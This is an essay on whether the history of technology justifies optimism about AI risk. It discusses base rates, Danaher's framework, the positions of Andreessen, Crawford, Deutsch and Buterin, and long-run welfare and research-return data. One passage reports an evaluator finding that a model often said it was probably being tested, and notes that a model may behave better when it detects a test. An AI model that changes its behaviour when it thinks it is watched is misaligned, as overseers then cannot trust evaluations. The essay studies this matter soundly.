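# Does history justify technological optimism about AI risk?

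## What is technological optimism, and what would make it evidence?

Technological optimism, also called techno-optimism, is the view that technology plays a large part in making things go well. People who hold it usually point to the past few centuries, in which new machines, medicines and methods have, on the whole, left people richer, healthier and longer-lived. The view is common in progress studies, a movement named in 2019 that studies the causes of scientific, technological and economic progress in order to promote it. Many people also apply the view to artificial intelligence (AI). Before looking at AI itself, they start with an optimistic prior, the assumption that a new technology will probably turn out well.

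*Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (Slashdot, November 2026) quotes an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, doubt that anyone can safely release the most powerful models the companies have built. Suppose two people consider one of these unreleased models. One says that people also feared trains and the first computers, and it worked out every time. The other answers that this proves nothing, because trains and early computers could not do what this model can do.

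The optimist could cite Schlott (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute whose full title adds that technology makes lives better. The optimist could also cite Kitson (2026), *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, which recalls newspapers of the 1940s warning that the electronic computer would reduce people to serfs. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee took the other side (testimony on openparliament.ca). The witness granted that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong, but said that some were right and that nuclear weapons turned out to be real.

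So far the two readers disagree only about how much history should count before anyone examines the model, and that seems typical. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the public split over AI's future to contrasting views of history and technological change more than to technical disputes. In *Conditional Values* (2026), a survey study of attitudes across countries, a general belief in the benefits of science and technology predicted favourable views of AI better than any other answer did. The margin was modest, since dropping that question lowered the statistical model's score by about 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So people do reason from technology in general to AI. Whether they should is a question about evidence, and answering it requires a few terms.

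### Base rates, priors and posteriors

A commuter has taken the same bus on 50 mornings, and it came late on 10 of them. The base rate of an outcome is how often it has occurred among past cases of the same kind, so the base rate of lateness here is 20%. The 50 mornings are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. On the 51st morning, before looking outside, the commuter can sensibly put the chance of a late bus at 20%. This is a prior, a probability assigned before a given piece of evidence comes in.

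Then the curtains open and there is snow. It had snowed on 6 of the 10 late mornings and on 6 of the 40 punctual ones. That makes 12 snowy mornings, half of them late, so the commuter's posterior, the probability after taking the snow into account, is 50%. The same sum in the form of Bayes's rule is

P(late | snow) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5.

Snow counts as evidence of lateness because it is four times as common on late mornings (60%) as on on-time ones (15%). If snow were equally common on both, the commuter would have no reason to change the 20% estimate.

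An optimist about AI who has looked only at the history of technology is like the commuter who hasn't opened the curtains. That position is reasonable given the information, as the commuter's answer of 20% was. But whatever sets AI apart from earlier inventions is further evidence, like the snow outside. The commuter could look up a dozen earlier snowy mornings, whereas we have no such record of comparable cases for AI. People also disagree about which inventions belong in a reference class with AI at all.

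A base rate must also measure the outcome being predicted. You can't work out how often a bus crashes from how often it runs late. The gravest worry about AI is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, such as lasting loss of control to AI. A high base rate of inventions that improved life measures a different outcome, so deriving a probability of catastrophe from it requires further argument.

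### Danaher's four premises

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), set out what a full argument for the view would need. Danaher treats optimism as a stance, a lasting commitment that combines beliefs, values and a policy for action, and so is more than a forecast. (Danaher later defends a modest optimism on just those grounds, as a commitment to act.) A stance still needs reasons, and the template for them has four premises:

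1. Facts: certain things are probably true of the world now, or will be.
2. Values: certain criteria separate good from bad.
3. Evaluation: by those criteria, the facts mean that the good probably prevails over the bad.
4. Technology: technology probably plays a key role in bringing that about.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should be a technological optimist. Danaher took the first three from the philosopher Margaret Boden's 1966 list of what any rational optimism requires, and added the technology premise himself. A pessimist can fill in the same template with opposite claims.

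Danaher's model case is *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in which the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the world has improved over the past 250 to 300 years on all his criteria, which include life expectancy, child mortality, infectious disease, poverty, democratic government and pollution. Anyone can check much of this, for example by using registers of births and deaths to see whether fewer children die. Danaher agrees that more evidence could in principle settle such disputes. But records cover only the past and present half of the facts premise. Danaher thinks that people can make plausible predictions about technology a few years ahead and that longer-term predictions are dubious. For advanced AI, the facts premise is mostly prediction, which history can support but not replace.

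The technology premise is harder to check, even for the past. Death records can show that deaths fell after a vaccine arrived, but to estimate how many people would have died without it, a historian has to compare places that got it early with places that got it late, or find another proxy. Pinker himself adds a complication by crediting reason, science and humanism as the underlying cause of progress and inventions as the more immediate one. If he is right, the same inventions might have done much less good under worse institutions. Danaher concludes that inventions and institutions are both necessary and that neither is enough alone.

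Historical evidence cannot confirm the values premise. Historians can measure incomes, but someone who thinks a simple life is better than a rich one has not made a factual mistake. The evaluation premise has the same problem. Once people agree on the criteria and their weights, evaluation is mostly calculation. But when lifespans rise while wildlife declines, it takes a value judgment to decide how much of one makes up for a loss of the other.

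### Must the good prevail, or only increase?

For Danaher, an optimist believes that the good prevails over the bad by a considerable margin, so improvement alone does not justify optimism. In Danaher's example, a bad world stays the same except that everyone gets an extra ice cream each week, which makes it better but gives no grounds for optimism. Danaher also points out that "better" needs a comparison, and that almost anyone could qualify as an optimist if the chosen alternative were bad enough.

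The philosopher Peter Königs accepts the framework but rejects this definition. He argues that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world much better is surely a technological optimist, even if that person has never thought about whether good outweighs evil overall. People ask about technological optimism because they want to know whether to speed technology up or hold it back, which depends on whether it makes things better or worse.

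Königs then adds risk to the definition. An optimist about a technology thinks its arrival is preferable to the status quo, given how likely and how desirable each possible outcome is. Somebody who thinks a technology has an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of ending humanity expects a good result but is a pessimist by this definition.

The choice of definition determines what a person would have to count. Danaher's version, "the good prevails", is a judgment about the whole world, which has only one history, so it provides no set of cases. A person could be right that the good prevails today, and that technology is the reason, and still have no base rate for the next invention. "This technology made things better" is a claim about a single case, so we can assess it for many technologies and count the results. If 90 inventions in 100 improved matters, the base rate of improvement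 is 90%.

If the definition includes risk, even that count isn't enough, because the size of each benefit and harm matters too. Suppose each of the 90 good inventions added one unit of benefit and each of the 10 bad ones did 20 units of harm. The base rate of improvement is still 90%, but the total is a net loss of 110 units. A list of results also leaves out the odds, so a bad gamble that happened to pay off appears only as a success. For AI, Königs's version with risk included is more useful because it accounts for a small chance of an enormous loss, though Danaher's question, "better than what?", is still a problem for it.

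Optimists often make their claim about technology as a whole, which brings back the counting problem. In the textbook chapter *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, the optimist concedes that some inventions did no good but holds that modern technology taken together has brought enormous benefits. A few very beneficial inventions can account for that total, so it doesn't show how often a single invention does good. The blog post *The techno-optimist's fallacy* criticizes the inference from the overall benefit to the benefit of a particular technology. It gives the example of fentanyl, where higher productivity in supplying the drug is hardly something to welcome.

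### Four claims in one sentence

"Technology turns out well" can be a claim about frequency, mechanism, value, or the burden of proof. People often switch between these claims without noticing, and evidence bears on each differently.

Technological optimism can be a claim about frequency, that most past technologies had good results. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this claim in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, where he holds that technology usually makes life better for most people, with exceptions. The strength of the claim depends on which technologies are counted. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has defended optimism by recalling the old fear that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 km/h. *AI risk and survivorship bias* reconstructs the argument: people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, AI is a new technology, so people probably overestimate the risks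 of AI. This form of argument is reasonable, but the objection is that every technology on the list turned out to be safe. A list of fears that came to nothing will make fear look unfounded, however many other fears came true. A count becomes evidence when the person compiling it chooses cases without regard to how they turned out.

LeCun's argument also differs from Smith's in that it counts warnings, whereas Smith's counts technologies. A technology can do great good even though a warning about it was sound, and a harmful one can arrive with no warning. Others count forecasters. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, finds talk of a 10% chance of extinction "hardly new" and lists eminent people who wrongly foresaw the end of civilization, though most of them were predicting wars. The historian Rutger Bregman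 (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, uses a track record to support worry, arguing that the experts who worry about AI have been right for ten years and those who call it hype have been wrong. But the failed forecasts he cites were about whether AI would keep improving, and a person can be right about that and wrong about catastrophe. Both records are about neighbouring subjects, so we should discount both equally as evidence about AI catastrophe.

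A mechanism claim gives a reason for past good results, and so some idea of when to expect more. The success of railways bears on AI only if some process that made railways turn out well is also at work now. Smith describes one such process, in which people suffered harm, saw the cause and corrected it. Factories, cars and air travel became tolerable or safe for the public after societies spent years working out labour rules and consumer protections. This process gives reason for optimism only about recoverable harm, meaning damage that leaves people able to learn from it and correct its cause.

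Smith therefore prefers "active" to "passive" optimism. Active optimism is the belief that technology will help if people choose the right policies, while passive optimism is the belief that it will help whatever they do. On the active view, complaints and warnings helped technology turn out well, so it would be odd to cite that success as a reason to ignore the next complaint.

Smith's main reason for the value claim, that progress is good, is that humans should have as much choice as possible, which Smith calls a moral intuition that facts cannot prove. Smith also worries that human expansion has been a disaster for most other animals, so the assessment of progress depends on who is counted. In *A reply to Noah Smith*, Karpf distinguishes Smith's "optimistic priors" from the target of Karpf's criticism, the "political project" of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Karpf describes that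 project as an effort to shield investors and founders from democratic accountability. If the charge is fair, it is a reason to oppose the project, but it doesn't affect the frequency claim, because people with an interest in a statistic may still have it right.

Finally, the sentence can work as a rule about the burden of proof, under which technology is presumed safe until someone shows otherwise. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers in debates over AI risk, found two who held that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, so no one may assign a probability to AI doom. Applied consistently, that requirement also rules out calling the chance negligible, since that is a probability too. The opposite rule about the burden of proof is that developers must prove a system safe before they release it. History cannot show either rule to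 be true or false.

We can choose between the two rules by comparing the losses from false alarms, which are warnings about harms that were not real, with the losses from missed warnings, which are sound warnings that nobody acted on in time. Let C be the loss from heeding a warning, and L the loss from the harm if it is real and nobody heeds the warning. If heeding prevents the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the probability that the warning is sound exceeds C/L. If L is a hundred times C, the threshold is 1%, and a history in which 95 out of 100 warnings came to nothing would still favour heeding the next one. Optimists can answer that C is far larger than worried people suppose, and some of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* argue that rules based on unfounded fear can stop the growth of knowledge. If C were half of L, the threshold would be 50%, and the same history would favour ignoring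 the warning.

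## What do techno-optimists and progress writers actually argue about AI?

People had much the same argument about scarcity fifty years ago. In the early 1970s, a group of self-proclaimed Malthusians warned of severe shortages unless societies took drastic steps quickly, and the technological optimists answered that there was little or no need to worry. The law professors Krier and Gillette (1985) recall in *The Un-Easy Case for Technological Optimism* that neither side could prove its case and that the debate "came down to believing whatever one wished". They add that the optimists won because most people wish to be optimistic.

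Krier and Gillette describe technological optimism as a term of art, an article of faith and a theory of politics. As a term of art, it has a meaning that specialists agree on, so they can test the claim behind it, such as that inventions will keep pace with growing demand. As an article of faith, it is something people believe without requiring a test. As a theory of politics, it is a view of how a society should handle its problems, including how much to leave to inventors and markets. Techno-optimists who write about AI often mix all three, so readers have to separate out the claims that evidence could change.

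Andreessen, Jason Crawford, David Deutsch and Vitalik Buterin cover most of the range of views. Crawford founded the Roots of Progress Institute and is a leading figure in progress studies, Deutsch is a physicist, and Buterin is a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. All four think highly of what technology has done so far, but they disagree about AI.

### Andreessen: no takeover, and no delay

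In June 2023 Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. It contains all four kinds of claim. The frequency claim is that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic. He then concedes that many new technologies did lead to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about. So the history of panics can't show that people are wrong to fear AI, though it can explain why they do.

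Some of his history is careless. He credits human intelligence with raising the standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. If an early farmer lived on the equivalent of a dollar a day, that increase would mean the average person now lives on $10,000 a day. The real rise is smaller, but still very large and enough for his argument.

He is more confident about jobs, and holds that every major technology has led to "more jobs at higher wages". In his account, machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire the workers whom the machines replaced. When he imagines AI replacing all existing human labour, he predicts productivity growth "far beyond any historical precedent". But if there is no precedent, we can't learn much about it from the history of looms and computers, and the prediction rests on economic theory. In his later manifesto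 he adds the theory of comparative advantage, according to which even someone who is best at everything gains by buying from others. This is a reason to expect some paid work for people, but it doesn't show that the pay would be enough to live on.

Andreessen hardly uses history when he argues about catastrophe. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that evolution never primed it to fight for survival, so it has no more wants than a toaster. These are claims about AI itself, so his argument depends on whether he has described AI correctly.

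However, a machine can pursue a goal without being alive. In a March 2026 essay about six weeks of programming with an AI, Crawford explains how developers turn a program that predicts text into an agent. They give it a scratchpad, some tools and a goal, and run it in a loop in which it plans, acts, checks whether it has reached the goal, and plans again if it hasn't. None of this requires evolution or a will to live. Andreessen could reply that a person supplied the goal, but the worry about misalignment is that a system, alive or not, will pursue something other than what that person meant.

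Andreessen also puts the burden of proof on people who fear an AI takeover. He calls the fear unscientific and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" The same standard applies to his own prediction that AI will not destroy the world, but in the a16z essay he names no observation that would change his mind. He also describes safety researchers as "paid to be doomers", though his own firm invests in companies that build AI, and having a financial stake doesn't make either side wrong.

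He does accept one commonly raised risk, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He would address it by relying on existing laws against those things and by using AI for defence, an idea close to LeCun's argument that people can build countermeasures. He calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk and concludes that the United States and its allies should develop AI as fast as they can.

The essay also has a theory of how regulation goes wrong. During Prohibition in the United States, Baptists sincerely supported the ban on alcohol, and bootleggers profited from it. Andreessen thinks reform movements usually end with the bootleggers, the people who stand to profit, getting what they want. His example is the banking law that Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, since the banks that were then "too big to fail" are now much larger. If he is right about this pattern, acting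 on warnings about AI does more harm than the people giving them suppose, so a warning would have to meet a higher standard to justify action, even though the danger would be no less likely.

Four months later, Andreessen (2023) set out much the same outlook as a creed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where many paragraphs begin "We believe". One belief is that there is "no material problem" that more technology cannot solve, which he supports by pairing starvation with the Green Revolution, darkness with electric light, and pandemics with vaccines. Like a list of fears that never came true, this list leaves out the counterexamples.

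Better evidence comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, with the rest going to society. Andreessen takes this to show that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. The estimate answers the complaint that only inventors get rich from inventions. But it measures how the benefits are shared, so it doesn't address the fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

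The manifesto uses its strongest language for its value claims. Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, are "a form of murder". Suppose that delaying AI by a year leads to 10 million deaths that better medicine would have prevented, but that safety work during that year lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. On average, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers that chance by more than 10 million in 8 billion, or 0.125 percentage points. Somebody who is certain that a takeover is impossible, and who sets other catastrophes aside, will put the reduction at zero and see the delay as pure loss. The accusation of murder therefore depends on the toaster argument, because anyone less certain has to weigh the deaths caused by delay against the lives that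 safety work could save.

Andreessen does not make that comparison in the manifesto. He puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for what he calls a six-decade campaign of demoralization. He also writes that the Precautionary Principle, the rule of holding back a technology until it is known to be safe, would have prevented nearly all progress since fire. That is a serious objection to applying the rule to every technology, but a person could accept it and still want the rule for a few that might do permanent harm.

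In Krier and Gillette's terms, the manifesto reads as an article of faith, and it is also a theory of politics, although Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". He names central planning, socialism and bureaucracy as enemies and calls free markets the best way to run a technological economy. Other optimists hope to get past politics altogether. The policy analyst James Pethokoukis, in his book *The Conservative Futurist* (2023), divides people into "Up Wing", who expect technology and growth to solve big problems, and "Down Wing", who fear change, and he considers this division more important than left and right. He wants to develop AI at full speed.

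A review in The New Atlantis, *Accelerating to Where?*, objects that Pethokoukis replaces disputes about ends with calculations about means, and that new technologies always bring new political disputes. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a scholarly article critical of the movement, similarly says it treats technology as "a route out of political and ethical contestations of all kinds". The criticism seems right about AI, because how much risk to accept, and on whose behalf, is a dispute about ends, and calling the cautious side Down Wing doesn't resolve it.

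Andreessen has given little sign of changing his mind. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, an October 2023 podcast episode in which he and his co-founder discuss the manifesto. The reissue is weak evidence that he still holds the view.

### Crawford: real risks that people can solve

Crawford is at least as enthusiastic about the history of technology but draws a different conclusion from it. He wrote *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* for The Roots of Progress when fears of AI had just reached the major newspapers. In it, he asks readers who love technology to resist the temptation to argue against every prediction of doom. He writes that pessimists often become fatalistic and optimists complacent. He argues for "solutionism", which means admitting that the risks are real, looking for them early and working out how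 to remove them.

Crawford also makes a claim about frequency, but it points in the opposite direction from Andreessen's. He writes that there are risks to AI, "as there are to almost any new technology". If the question is how often a new technology causes some new danger, the base rate is close to 100%, and the history that optimists cite becomes a reason to expect trouble. Crawford adds that people can see this without believing in misaligned goals, because ordinary software bugs could cause disasters once AI controls cars, power plants and financial markets.

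Crawford's optimism rests on the mechanism that Smith described, in which people correct a harm once they have seen its cause, and he counts the resulting safety as part of progress. The drawback, in his words, was that "people had to die before safety measures were put in place", and he wants developers of new technologies to find the problems first. Andreessen holds that every problem has a technological solution, but Crawford argues in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, a chapter of his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, that some solutions come from law, education or culture.

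The chapter opens with a list of the harms and risks of progress, including pollution, accidents, radiation and "rogue AI". Rogue AI may not belong with the others, because people could not recover from a permanent loss of control. Solutionism could still work for such a danger, but only through the newer method of foreseeing the problem and testing for it in advance.

Much therefore depends on whether the tests work. In a 2024 exchange with Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, Crawford compared METR, a group that evaluates AI models, to Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical goods when faulty wiring was burning buildings down. In his digest of 20 February 2026, Crawford reported that Apollo Research, another evaluation group, had tried to assess Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour but declined to give a formal assessment because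 the model so often generated text saying that it was probably being tested. This weakens Crawford's comparison, because a model, unlike an electrical appliance, may behave better when it detects a test.

In the same digest Crawford quotes Chris Painter of METR, who wrote of society's readiness for highly capable AI, "We are not prepared." Painter complained that models were improving faster than anyone could build tests for them, so that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in". Solutionism allows for hard problems, so Painter's warning does not refute it. But the safety record of electrical appliances is weaker support for optimism about AI than it first appears, because appliance inspectors had tests they could trust.

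Crawford does not think the classic scenario, in which an AI steadily pursues a wrong goal, is "any less worrying than before". He discusses an Anthropic paper that suggests powerful AI may instead fail incoherently, more like an industrial accident. An optimist might welcome this, because industrial accidents are the sort of thing people have learned to prevent. Crawford agrees that the accident scenario deserves more attention, but he doubts that the finding will hold as AI improves, since a more coherent system is better able to pursue a wrong goal.

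### Why Crawford won't give a number

In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford compare the progress movement with effective altruism (EA), which tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. Many effective altruists will give a p(doom), their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Crawford says people in the progress movement tend to refuse, appealing to Knightian uncertainty, a situation with so many unknowns that nobody can sensibly put odds on the outcomes.

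Collier also has doubts about p(doom). One person may use it to mean extinction and another to mean a future in which AI keeps humans confined to Earth, and a number can give a false impression of rigour. But she doesn't accept that the question is unknowable. People who argue that AI is a risk start from existing systems and predict how they will develop over years or decades. She says that claiming complete uncertainty means having no idea whether the world faces a technological singularity or centuries of business as usual. Someone could argue instead that the case against doom is overwhelming, but that is an empirical claim they would have to defend.

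Collier's argument seems stronger, at least for policy, because Crawford's proposals rule out some estimates of the risk even though he gives none himself. Crawford favours thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and responsible scaling policies, in which companies commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. He opposes licences for chips or training runs, and new agencies that must approve each system, especially if they see their job as ensuring systems are "proven safe". This combination makes sense if the danger is large enough to justify testing, but either the danger is too small or regulators are too clumsy to justify giving them a veto.

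Collier also applies the historical test to her own side. People who work on AI safety sometimes ask whether their principles would have led them to delay the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. If a rule for restricting AI would also have stopped printing, its defenders need to explain how AI differs. She grants that the United States made a terrible mistake by overregulating nuclear power, and says she can easily imagine effective altruists causing a similar one.

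Crawford suggests that the two movements may differ mainly in temperament, with EA worried about what could go wrong with a technology and the progress movement excited about what could go right. He suspects that rational argument can do little to change this difference. Krier and Gillette make a similar complaint about the 1970s. Yet both writers in this exchange want better tests, protection against pandemics and secure DNA synthesis, and experience could help settle the points on which they differ, such as whether a regulator would block useful models.

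Crawford's political forecast has held up less well than his view of the risks. In his plea for solutionism, he argued that safety was the only politically viable path, because a worried public would adopt some other programme if technologists didn't offer one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that public worry later peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, and a backlash followed. As of 2025–2026, he writes, "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions". Politicians could evidently take a path other than safety. This doesn't undermine Crawford's main reason for caring about safety, which was never political.

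### Deutsch: soluble is not the same as solved

Deutsch supplies the philosophy behind much of this writing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that problems are inevitable but soluble. He also argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow with the right knowledge, so every failure to prevent an evil comes from not knowing enough. Crawford borrows his point that each solution creates new problems, and Andreessen ends his manifesto with Deutsch's statement that people have "a duty to be optimistic" because the future is open.

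Deutsch's principle that problems are soluble is a claim about mechanism, though many readers mistake it for a generalization from history. It would be true even if most inventions had turned out badly, as long as knowledge could have prevented the harm, so it can't supply a base rate. "Soluble" means that a solution exists, not that anyone will find it in time. Danaher distinguishes optimists who think the good must prevail from those who think it probably will and those who think only that it can. Deutsch's principle supports the claim that it can. Andreessen needs a much stronger claim, because he describes markets and invention as an upward spiral that never ends.

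Deutsch does argue for speed in a passage from the book, quoted in Ricochet's *Does Techno-Optimism Have a Place in US politics?* He writes that strategies to prevent foreseeable disasters are "bound to fail eventually" and can do nothing about unforeseeable ones. To prepare for those, people need "rapid progress in science and technology" and as much wealth as possible. This argument is persuasive for dangers that exist whatever people do. An asteroid will arrive on the same date however fast research goes, so faster research leaves more time to use the results. The argument is less persuasive when the research itself may produce the danger, because going faster then brings both the danger and the means of dealing with it sooner. A precaution that eventually fails may also be worth having if it lasts long enough for somebody to find a better one.

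On AI itself, Deutsch's followers rely on other parts of his philosophy. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* describes how its writer spent about a decade convinced that AI was humanity's greatest threat, then changed position after reading Deutsch on universality, creativity and the theory of knowledge. The writer came to think that the usual case for AI risk rests on a mistaken view of knowledge, prediction and personhood. Deutsch has argued that a machine with general intelligence would be a person, and that humans should treat it as one. If he is right, the moral question changes a good deal. But his claim is not obviously reassuring about safety, because people can be dangerous, and the history of railways or vaccines provides no evidence for it.

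### Buterin: speed up the defences

Buterin answered Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 in his essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it usually does great harm. But he made an exception for AI because he saw it as a new kind of mind that could overtake humans and replace them as the dominant species. He proposed "d/acc" (defensive, decentralized or differential acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software.

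Buterin argues that when attacking is easy and defending is hard, people need a powerful authority to protect them, and that authority may become a danger too. If defending is easier, they can stay safe without one. On this view, the useful historical comparison is between technologies that favour defenders and technologies that favour attackers, since a single base rate for "technology" would lump vaccines together with nerve gas.

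A related but older idea is differential technological development, which Nielsen (2024) defines as slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that improve safety. He traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, doesn't assume that markets will do this unaided, and describes the task as aligning the values and institutions of a liberal society, including markets, with this goal. Later that year, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asked how a civilization can supply enough safety to match its growing power. He asks this as an optimist, but the question suggests he doesn't think safety comes automatically.

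It is hard to know which technologies are defensive. Collier points out that Bostrom, in the essay that introduced the term, thought humanity might have to build general AI sooner to protect people from self-replicating nanotechnology. Two decades later, many people have reversed those priorities. Collier and Crawford agree that steering is possible, but Crawford complains that people praise it in the abstract far more often than they work out what to do in a given field, and that without such work it turns into general calls to slow down. Collier answers with examples from biology, including security for DNA synthesis machines, wastewater monitoring for viruses, and germicidal ultraviolet light. Defensive uses are fairly clear in biology but less so in AI, because the same model can find software flaws for people who want to fix them and for people who want to exploit them.

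Buterin has, if anything, become more cautious. In January 2025 he wrote that he would start with legal liability for harm done by AI. If that proved too weak, he would favour being able to cut the world's large-scale computing power by 90% or more for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. Andreessen thinks that kind of control leads to tyranny, and Crawford opposes even the licensing of chips. In early 2026, after AI agents wrote a three-million-line web browser, Buterin replied that he would have been more impressed by 3,000 lines with a computer-checked proof of security. He thought code was becoming almost free and the next challenge was "pushing everything up to the top tier of security". Crawford quoted the remark and agreed.

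| Author | Main claim | Kind of claim | View of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | AI will improve nearly everything, and delay costs lives | All four, with value the most prominent | AI takeover is a category error; misuse and Chinese dominance are the real dangers |
| Crawford | People can find and solve the risks of AI without halting it | Mainly mechanism; opposes a duty to prove safety before release | A real risk, to which he will not assign a probability |
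| Deutsch | Every problem is soluble, given the right knowledge | Mechanism, with a duty to be optimistic | Nobody can foresee every disaster, so knowledge and wealth are the best preparation |
| Buterin | People should speed up defensive technologies first | Mechanism and value | A serious risk that sets AI apart from other technologies |

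## How well have new technologies turned out, and how soon?

Andreessen, Crawford, Deutsch and Buterin disagree about AI, but they all think technology has made life much better so far. They are right about the long-run averages, and the gains are large enough that this would hold even if the figures were quite inaccurate.

### The long-run gains

In 1800 no country had a life expectancy above 40 years and the world average was under 30, according to Our World in Data's *Twice as long* (2018). Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* puts the world average at 32 in 1900 and 73 in 2023. Much of the rise is due to fewer children dying, but people of every age now live longer.

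| Measure | Early figure | Later figure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World life expectancy | Under 30 years (1800) | 32 years (1900) | 73 years (2023) |
| Children who die before 15 | About half (before 1800) | About a quarter (1950) | About 4% |
| People in extreme poverty | 76% (1820) | 50% (mid-1950s) | 10% (2018) |

The poverty figures come from *Global extreme poverty*, by the economic historian Michail Moatsos. For each country and year, he estimates the cost of a basic diet, housing, clothing and heating, and the share of people who could not afford it. The number of extremely poor people hardly changed between 1820 (757 million) and 2018 (764 million), but the number of people who were not extremely poor rose from about 240 million to nearly 7 billion.

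The early figures are rough. Moatsos gives every region the lowest of four quality grades for both 1820 and 1870, and his direct price data begin only in 1924. In *Extreme poverty isn't natural, it's created*, the anthropologist Jason Hickel objects to older estimates based on national income. Those estimates implied that about 40% of Americans were extremely poor in 1820, while the economic historian Robert Allen, who worked from what people could buy, put the share near zero. Hickel's objection to the older series is a good one, but Moatsos uses Allen's approach and still finds that three-quarters of the world was extremely poor in 1820. The long decline therefore doesn't depend on the method Hickel criticizes.

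Income per person in the United States is about 25 times what it was in 1820. For the world as a whole, it has risen more than tenfold, according to estimates begun by the economist Angus Maddison. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) takes World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and projects them backwards using growth rates from Maddison's successors and, before 1820, from Maddison himself. An error in an early growth rate therefore affects the estimates for every earlier year, but no plausible error is large enough to mean that incomes stagnated.

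Progress against child deaths and extreme poverty has slowed since 2015. About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, according to *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) by UN IGME, the United Nations group that estimates child deaths. The death rate has fallen by about 60% since 1990, but WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) reports that the decline has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. The share of people in extreme poverty has fallen by only three percentage points since 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty*. If countries stay on their current paths, that share will rise from about 10% to about 15% by 2050, according to the World Bank's *Extreme Poverty*.

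The gains also began late. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) compiles studies of ancient Rome, medieval Japan, imperial China and other societies, and in nearly all of them about half of children died before adulthood. The average among hunter-gatherers was 49%, though most of those studied lived in modern times and are an imperfect guide to prehistory. Still, it seems that people took up farming, writing, iron and printing without much improving a child's chance of growing up. Someone compiling a base rate in 1750 could have listed many inventions and found no lasting gain on this measure. The gains that optimists cite came mostly in the past two centuries, and in most of the world mostly after 1900.

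### What a dollar of research returns

The estimate Andreessen cites, that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, comes from Nordhaus's 2004 paper "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy", which studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus treated innovation as a fall in production costs, and asked how much of the savings companies kept as extra profit instead of passing on to customers through lower prices. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of these savings at first, and that the extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up.

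A simplified calculation shows how an inventor's initial 7% share becomes about 2% of the total value. Suppose an invention saves $100 a year forever and the discount rate is 9% a year. The savings are worth 100/0.09, or about $1,111, today. The inventor's share starts at $7 a year and shrinks by 20% a year on top of the discounting, so it is worth 7/(0.09 + 0.20), or about $24, which is 2.2% of the total.

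Nordhaus's figure is a share, so it doesn't say how large the total is. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate the total by imagining that a country stops all research for one year and then carries on exactly as before. It saves a year's research spending, but every later improvement arrives a year late, so the country is slightly poorer in every future year. The return on research is the value of that lost income divided by the money saved:

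Benefit per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y)

Here g is the yearly growth of income per person, r is the discount rate, and x/y is research spending as a share of national income. For the United States, Jones and Summers use 1.8% for g, 5% for r and 2.7% for x/y, which gives (0.018/0.05)/0.027, or about $13.30 in benefits per dollar of research.

Jones and Summers then look for reasons why this estimate might be too high. If research took 20 years to pay off, which is longer than most of the evidence suggests, the return would fall to $4.90. If new ideas were useful only once companies had built them into new machinery, the cost of the machinery would bring the return down to between $4 and $5.30. Some improvements cost nothing, as when workers get better at a job by doing it, and accounting for them would lower the return further. The estimate could also be too low, because official statistics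 understate the value of new products and national income leaves out most of the value of a longer life. They settle on about $5 as a conservative figure and think $10 or even $20 is easy to reach.

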